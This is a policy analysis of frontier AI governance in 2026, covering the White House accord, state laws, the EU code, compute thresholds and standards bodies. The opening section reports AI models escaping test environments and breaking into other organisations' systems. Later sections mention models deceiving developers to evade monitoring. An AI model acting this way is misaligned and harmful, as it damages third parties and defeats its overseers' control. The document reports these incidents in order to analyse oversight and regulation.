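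The incidents show how little the older promises covered, since a company could keep its promise to test a model and still fail to contain it during the test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. All three companies had promised in 2023 to red-team their models for cyber abilities, and some of the harm happened during tests of this general kind.

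Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI employees raised cybersecurity concerns that went unheeded months before one of the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had asked for faster testing. Outsiders could not have learned of such a conflict from any published framework, and a study of public documents would have missed it.

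In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. The report had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

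The review also shows a limit of studies that measure disclosure. Scoring Anthropic on its public documents would rightly have given it credit for publishing a risk report and allowing outside review, but would have made its monitoring look better than it was. METR's finding also won't hold indefinitely, because it relies on the models' limited capability as a safeguard, and each new model is more capable.

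### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the July 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories.

The accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensures that its models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved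 and oversees the fixes.

The text gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX took part in place of its subsidiary, xAI.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Controls on the models | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
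| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, which is odd because an auditor needs something to measure the controls against. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. A company could then pass an honest audit against a low standard, much as a driverless-car maker can comply with UL 4600 while choosing its own level of acceptable risk. But the accord says the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common minimum may come later.

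Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord adds outside auditors and board oversight, and it deals directly with models that hack other systems. Compliance is also easier to check, because the promise to hire an auditor is specific and due by the end of the year. But the accord's four layers leave out earlier promises, such as marking AI-generated images and rewarding people who report flaws, and they do not include publishing the audit results. A future study like Wang and colleagues' could easily confirm that companies had hired auditors but would have difficulty learning what the auditors found.

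Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that any consequences for missing them are unknown. Stan more accurately calls the pledges voluntary.

Trump also argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. If that is a good reason not to have government inspectors, it also counts against the external auditors in the accord he had just signed.

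The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likewise called it "a start". For now, the accord accompanies a decision not to regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The road-safety regulator took a similar approach to automatic braking in 2017.

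The cases differ, though, because the regulator cited the carmakers' pledge as a reason for its decision, while Trump had opposed federal AI legislation before the accord existed. Congress was also deadlocked for separate reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson said agreement was "elusive" and that new technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The accord may give opponents of legislation another argument, but there is little evidence so far that it prevented a law.

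Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company that had already built an internal team and hired an auditor would find it cheaper to comply with a later law requiring both. The early braking systems lowered the cost of complying with the 2024 rule in the same way.

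Two international texts followed within weeks. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. The ten Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and their supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding they are.

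### Who counts as an independent auditor

The external audit is the most valuable part of the accord because it would give an outsider regular access to a company's controls. The accord does not define independence, though. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. It could also agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the worst risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

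Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would bring work to firms like Schellman and could shut out others, including small research groups that know more about how models behave. Other commentators have a similar commercial interest. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) write for Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest audit firms, and their *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* advises boards to oversee AI more actively.

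The criticism is still correct, because anyone can see that the definition is missing. The commercial interest matters more when judging the proposed remedy. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Disclosure would take little effort and would help whoever does the audit. Accreditation is more doubtful, since an accreditor needs an agreed method to check, and the methods for detecting misalignment are still weak. An accredited firm could follow every procedure and still miss misalignment. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the necessary skills.

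The accord lets a company choose any auditor, whereas the European rules for connected devices limit manufacturers to government-approved assessors. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, whose members have a duty to shareholders as well as an interest in safety. METR's review of Anthropic was useful to outsiders because METR could see material that the company had withheld from the public and then publish its disagreement. The accord doesn't guarantee auditors that access or the right to publish.

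## Frontier AI laws: what they took from the companies' commitments

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, but that not every developer reported enough to protect the public (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, archived by AGORA). New York's legislature repeated this finding almost word for word in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

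The optimistic hypothesis predicts that a law will extend a voluntary practice to firms that had held out, as happened here. But both states had first tried to require more.

### The stricter bills that came first

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

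After the controversy, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 followed this approach. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic, which was already doing most of what the bill required, endorsed it.

New York made the same retreat in nine months. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments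 removed the prohibition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These bills supply part of the missing comparison because they show what two legislatures would have required if their governors had agreed. The companies' frameworks gave both states a fallback, since a duty to publish a framework is easier to pass when the main developers already have one. But Newsom objected to the scope of SB 1047 and Hochul to the vagueness of RAISE, and each could have objected even if no company had written a framework. In that case, California might have had no law.

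### What the laws copied, added and left out

Most of the duties in the California and New York laws fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above a computing threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York originally defined this group by a computing test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue narrowed it.

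The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to meet them.

| Subject | Companies' earlier promises | California and New York | EU Act and code | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one and comply with it | Write one, follow it and give it to the regulator | Copied, with legal force |
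| Acceptable risk | Company sets its own thresholds | Company sets its own thresholds | Company sets its own criteria and must justify them | Left to the company |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No such duty | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Dropped by the states, kept in the code |
| Outside testing | Have outsiders help to attack models | Describe the use of outside assessors and report their involvement | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclosure in the states, a stronger duty in the code |
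| Model weights | Protect them | Describe the protections | Protect them from outside attackers and insiders | Disclosure in the states, a stronger duty in the code |
| Serious incidents | No fixed duty to tell a government | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Added |
| Whistleblowers | No promise | California protects staff who manage these risks, but New York's act has no such section | EU whistleblower law applies | Added, except in New York |
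| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | Added |

The states added ways to find out about problems, but let the companies decide how much risk is too much. They also dropped the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the companies' thresholds.

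The reporting duty is narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. In both states, the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

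Under either law, companies would probably not have to report an incident like Claude's break-ins during tests in 2026, with no injuries and modest damage. Regulators would therefore not hear about near misses, which provide much of the warning before a disaster in aviation and nuclear power.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for large frontier developers. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum to count as a large frontier developer, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. The European maximum for the second company would be $300 million. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for each violation, so repeated breaches would cost more, but delaying a launch by a month could easily cost a company more than the fine.

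New York's law has a stronger administrator than California's. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine write that the amended act gives New York's financial services department broad powers to make and enforce rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees that cover the cost of this work, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the office that receives incident reports was set up to handle emergencies such as wildfires.

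### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, using outside assessors and securing model weights. The developer must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if it describes what it removed and why.

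Supporters can argue that this makes voluntary promises enforceable. Suppose a company's framework says that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, it risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading customers. Now the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can also sue over any materially false statement that it complied, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

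The attorney general first has to find out that the company skipped the test. People outside the company may not know, so the law relies heavily on employees. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

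"Covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who overhears that the company has dropped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with a much more limited one. The law allowed this because it requires a company to keep its current promises and explain new ones, but not to keep earlier promises that the public and legislators had relied on.

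Critics can reply that such a law rewards vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 20 percentage points, while another promises "appropriate measures" if it finds "significant" risks. Both have published a framework that covers the subject, but the attorney general can measure whether the first developer's threshold has been crossed, while the second developer could defend almost any decision. Makers of driverless cars face the same incentive when they decide whether to commit publicly to a safety standard.

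Some parts of the laws discourage empty frameworks. A company must cover all ten subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them, a phrase that is not in California's law. New York's financial services department may be able to specify how much detail is enough. Customers and investors may also distrust an empty framework.

Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger. Researchers could find out by rating the frameworks again, a year or two after the laws took effect, against the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. For now, the enforcement argument is convincing for specific promises, such as running a named test before release. It gives little reason to think the laws limit risk, because a company can't break a limit it never promised.

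### The European code of practice

The EU set legal duties first and then asked for a code of practice detailing how to meet them. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, whether or not the developer signs the code. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must do so by other means. The code therefore works much like a means of compliance under the American drone rule.

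Industry took part in the drafting but did not control it. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, an advantage that campaign groups criticised.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and delivered the final text on 10 July, more than two months late. The early drafts required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code names four risks that signatories must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Company frameworks already covered most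 of these, so narrowing the list brought the code closer to what companies already did.

On manipulation, however, the code went further than some companies wanted. OpenAI had recently dropped its own persuasion threshold but signed the code anyway, so a shared text can evidently restore a risk category that a single company has dropped. Google DeepMind, whose parent company also signed, added a manipulation threshold two months after the code appeared. The timing suggests that the code influenced the decision, though Google DeepMind may have planned it anyway.

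Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed as well. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Like the American laws, the code lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. But the company has to define its criteria in advance, explain why they are appropriate, and send the Commission's AI Office a report applying them to each model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict the model's sale and impose fines. Officials can therefore challenge a framework for being too permissive, while California's attorney general can mainly act when a company departs from its own framework.

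### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion calculations. The number came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about models above that threshold. The order set the number as a stopgap and required the Commerce Department to replace it with a better test and keep that test current. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the number was already in SB 1047, and it later appeared in both the California and New York laws, along with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

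The original RAISE Act combined the number with a second test, a training cost above $100 million. The amendments removed that test and a clause that covered some smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. The disclosure showed how outdated the 10²⁶ threshold had become. An Anthropic researcher clarified that the operation counts for the Claude models include later training as well as the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,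 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

That clarification matters because the statute counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁵ would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall under the law. A model whose total stays below 10²⁶ is not a frontier model under California or New York law, however capable it is.

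Anthropic probably remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins to train a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement concerned only most of the year's models. One participant in the LessWrong thread guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable models, exceeded the threshold. If so, the duties divide as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Anthropic's models above 10²⁶ | Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ |
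|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must cover them | Need not cover them |
| Public report at release | Required | Not required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Encouraged |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Applies | Applies |

The last row differs because the whistleblower part of the law refers to all "foundation models", a broader category with no computing threshold. Anthropic may continue to publish safety reports on its smaller models, but it would again be doing so under a voluntary promise. A company that had never crossed the threshold would have none of these duties, including the one on whistleblowers.

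The gap will probably widen as developers find more efficient training methods. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁵. The later model would fall outside the law without being any safer. It would still fall under the European duties, because the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the law's threshold.

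Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored dangerous smaller models, then signed a law with the same threshold. Lawmakers foresaw the problem and required California's technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition so that it still describes the frontier. But the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change it. The states kept the federal order's threshold but not its provision letting an agency change the number. The threshold came from a government, so this kind of lock-in does not require an industry committee.

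A better test is hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

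Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and have independent evaluators inside the companies. That would measure danger more directly, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered. California's law directs the department to prefer definitions that make this simple to determine early. A practical compromise would apply the duties to every capable general-purpose model from a developer above the revenue threshold, and keep computing power as an additional trigger.

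### The voluntary testing framework

Meanwhile, the federal government has gained more influence over releases than either state has, without passing a statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. An earlier draft had allowed for access up to 90 days before release. According to Lawfare, the signed version cut this to 30 days and kept a statement that the order created no licensing requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order.

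Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out his reasoning. No single step created a licence, but after the action against Anthropic, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request.

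The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made the same point in June. The OpenAI case supports the argument well, since the company publicly called the restriction "bad news" and complied anyway. A true licensing system would also have public criteria, an application procedure and a right of appeal. The administration finished its framework in August but had not released it by mid-October, when Conner noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

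In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, law professor Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability to courts. Conner adds that the government could secretly favour one company over another, but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) views the order's design more favourably but objects that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that refuses to take part.

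That objection is weaker after the export controls, which showed that the government can act against a developer under other laws. It still holds for the order itself, and the next administration could ask for nothing. The pre-emption model assumes that firms offer a voluntary measure to avoid a law. Here the government offered the voluntary measure and enforced it with a threat. Safety may have improved as a result, but nobody outside can check what level the government requires, and legislatures have not seen the criteria, so they cannot copy them.

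### The bills in Congress

Federal legislators have gone further than the states since AI agents began breaking into real systems. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They took the bill from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. That draft already departed from the state laws in one useful way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that its definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been hurt, though it left out models that deceive their developers.

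*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress by early December. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, a provision with no counterpart in the companies' commitments.

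FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release, giving the administration's current practice a legal basis. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet safety standards written by the government, so companies would no longer choose their own acceptable level of risk. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI improves.

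FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises an earlier federal blueprint, argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a release requirement depends on the agency having enough staff and equipment, since an understaffed regulator would either delay every model or approve models it had barely examined.

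All three bills would set a minimum that state laws could exceed, unlike the SELF DRIVE Act for driverless cars. All three are far from passing. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill, and he has called for a single federal standard that overrides state AI laws, which none of the three would provide. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the companies would work under their own thresholds until mid-2028, apart from emergency orders to halt a model.

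## AI standards bodies: who writes the standards and who can tighten them

California, New York and the EU all let AI developers choose how much risk to accept. A standards body could set a common limit instead. Four bodies work on AI standards or tests, but none has set a limit on the risk from frontier models.

| Body | Members and votes | Funding | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's AI committee | National standards organisations, with one vote each | Membership fees and sales of standards | None, unless a law or contract cites a standard |
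| JTC 21, the European committee | European national standards organisations, with votes weighted by country | National members, with some EU money | Presumption of conformity, once the European Commission cites a standard |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None, because it is a US government office | About $15 million of federal money in 2026 | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies, which also run its board | Member companies | None |

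### The international and European committees

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, run a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can omit any of them if it explains why. Commercial certification firms check compliance. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

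The standard has much the same gap as the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes. It requires a company to have a process for setting goals but lets the company choose the goals. A frontier developer and a council that uses a chatbot to answer parking complaints could hold the same certificate.

The European Commission's researchers also found ISO/IEC 42001 a poor fit for the EU's AI Act, because the Act protects people affected by a product, while the standard is mainly about an organisation's own objectives. Companies' safety frameworks deal with frontier risks more directly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) identifies where these frameworks agree with international risk-management standards and where they differ, which gives a committee a starting point for combining them.

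JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. National standards organisations cast the votes, so a multinational company has no vote of its own, but its staff can join national delegations. Groups representing consumers, workers and small firms receive EU money to take part but cannot vote.

These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They cover subjects including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Frontier models fall under the separate code of practice, so even strict standards from JTC 21 would do little about the dangers that companies' safety frameworks address.

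The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed some drafts to skip the final vote, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. That was still too late for the duties for high-risk AI, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and EU legislators moved most of those duties to December 2027 and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028.

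The committee had a difficult job because engineers had seldom written standards for effects on fundamental rights. But the delay means that job applicants rejected by faulty software must wait 16 months longer for the law's protection. The EU had already delayed its radio equipment rules by a year while a committee finished its work. The AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission chose to postpone the Act's duties instead.

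### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in a January 2025 study. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group's campaigning may affect how it classifies people, and consultants do not all have the same interests. The headcount also doesn't measure voting power, because the national organisations cast the votes.

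The general finding is credible because supporters of industry standards also accept it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants AI companies to write binding rules under government supervision. He describes the private bodies that set technical standards for the AI Act as made up mostly of industry participants. People who attend the meetings can influence a draft long before the vote, and large companies can afford to send staff for years.

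### The American centre and the companies' forum

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that wrote the American security baseline for connected devices. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps develop standards. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but neither companies nor other agencies have to follow its advice.

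CAISI played only a small part in the government's decisions that summer to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House had removed one director after four days and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Britain's equivalent institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

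A House bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Transformer points out that more money alone would not give it authority. Two of the three federal bills on frontier AI would rely on licensed private assessors, and CAISI could supervise them if Congress gave it that job.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing risks, and its members share information about threats. Membership is voluntary, and no government agency supervises the forum. Thomas notes that xAI is the only major frontier developer outside it.

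### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body with a larger role. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they planned to create the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight and launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

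Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a supervised body in July. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model sold in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

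Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

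This history does not fit the pre-emption model well, because the companies asked for a supervisor and the government declined to provide one. Opponents of legislation could still cite a private authority as a reason not to legislate later, as they did with the carmakers' braking pledge.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The White House accord doesn't define an independent auditor, and certification could supply that definition. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how to divide that work with CAISI.

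It had also not settled who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though they could later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would write the benchmarks that determine which models are assessed. The companies have not explained what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Without a penalty, the authority would resemble the Frontier Model Forum, but with more detailed documents.

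### FINRA and Google's supervised alternative

The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar body in June, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. So far, the plan for the authority includes few of the features that give FINRA its power.

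| | Standards Authority, as planned | FINRA | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Undecided | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Every developer of a frontier model |
| Government supervisor | None | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A federal agency with a veto |
| Board | Undecided | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent and industry members, in unstated proportions |
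| Penalties | None announced | Fines, suspension and permanent bans | Binding rules, but no list of penalties |

A broker must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it can't escape a strict rule by leaving. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. It writes most of the rules for brokers, but the SEC can reject or rewrite them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

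Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. It gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but Kahn reports that it applied the label to none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 brokers deserved it, though SLCG may gain from criticism of brokers because it advises law firms in securities disputes. But FINRA's former enforcement chief also considers its fines too low, and says some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply properly.

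An AI regulator of this type might have only a dozen member companies. Thomas argues that a supervisor could watch so few companies closely, but admits that each would have far more influence than a typical broker. Suspending a member would also be harder. FINRA can ban one broker out of 3,000 with little effect on the market, but banning one of a dozen frontier developers could disrupt thousands of businesses that depend on its models.

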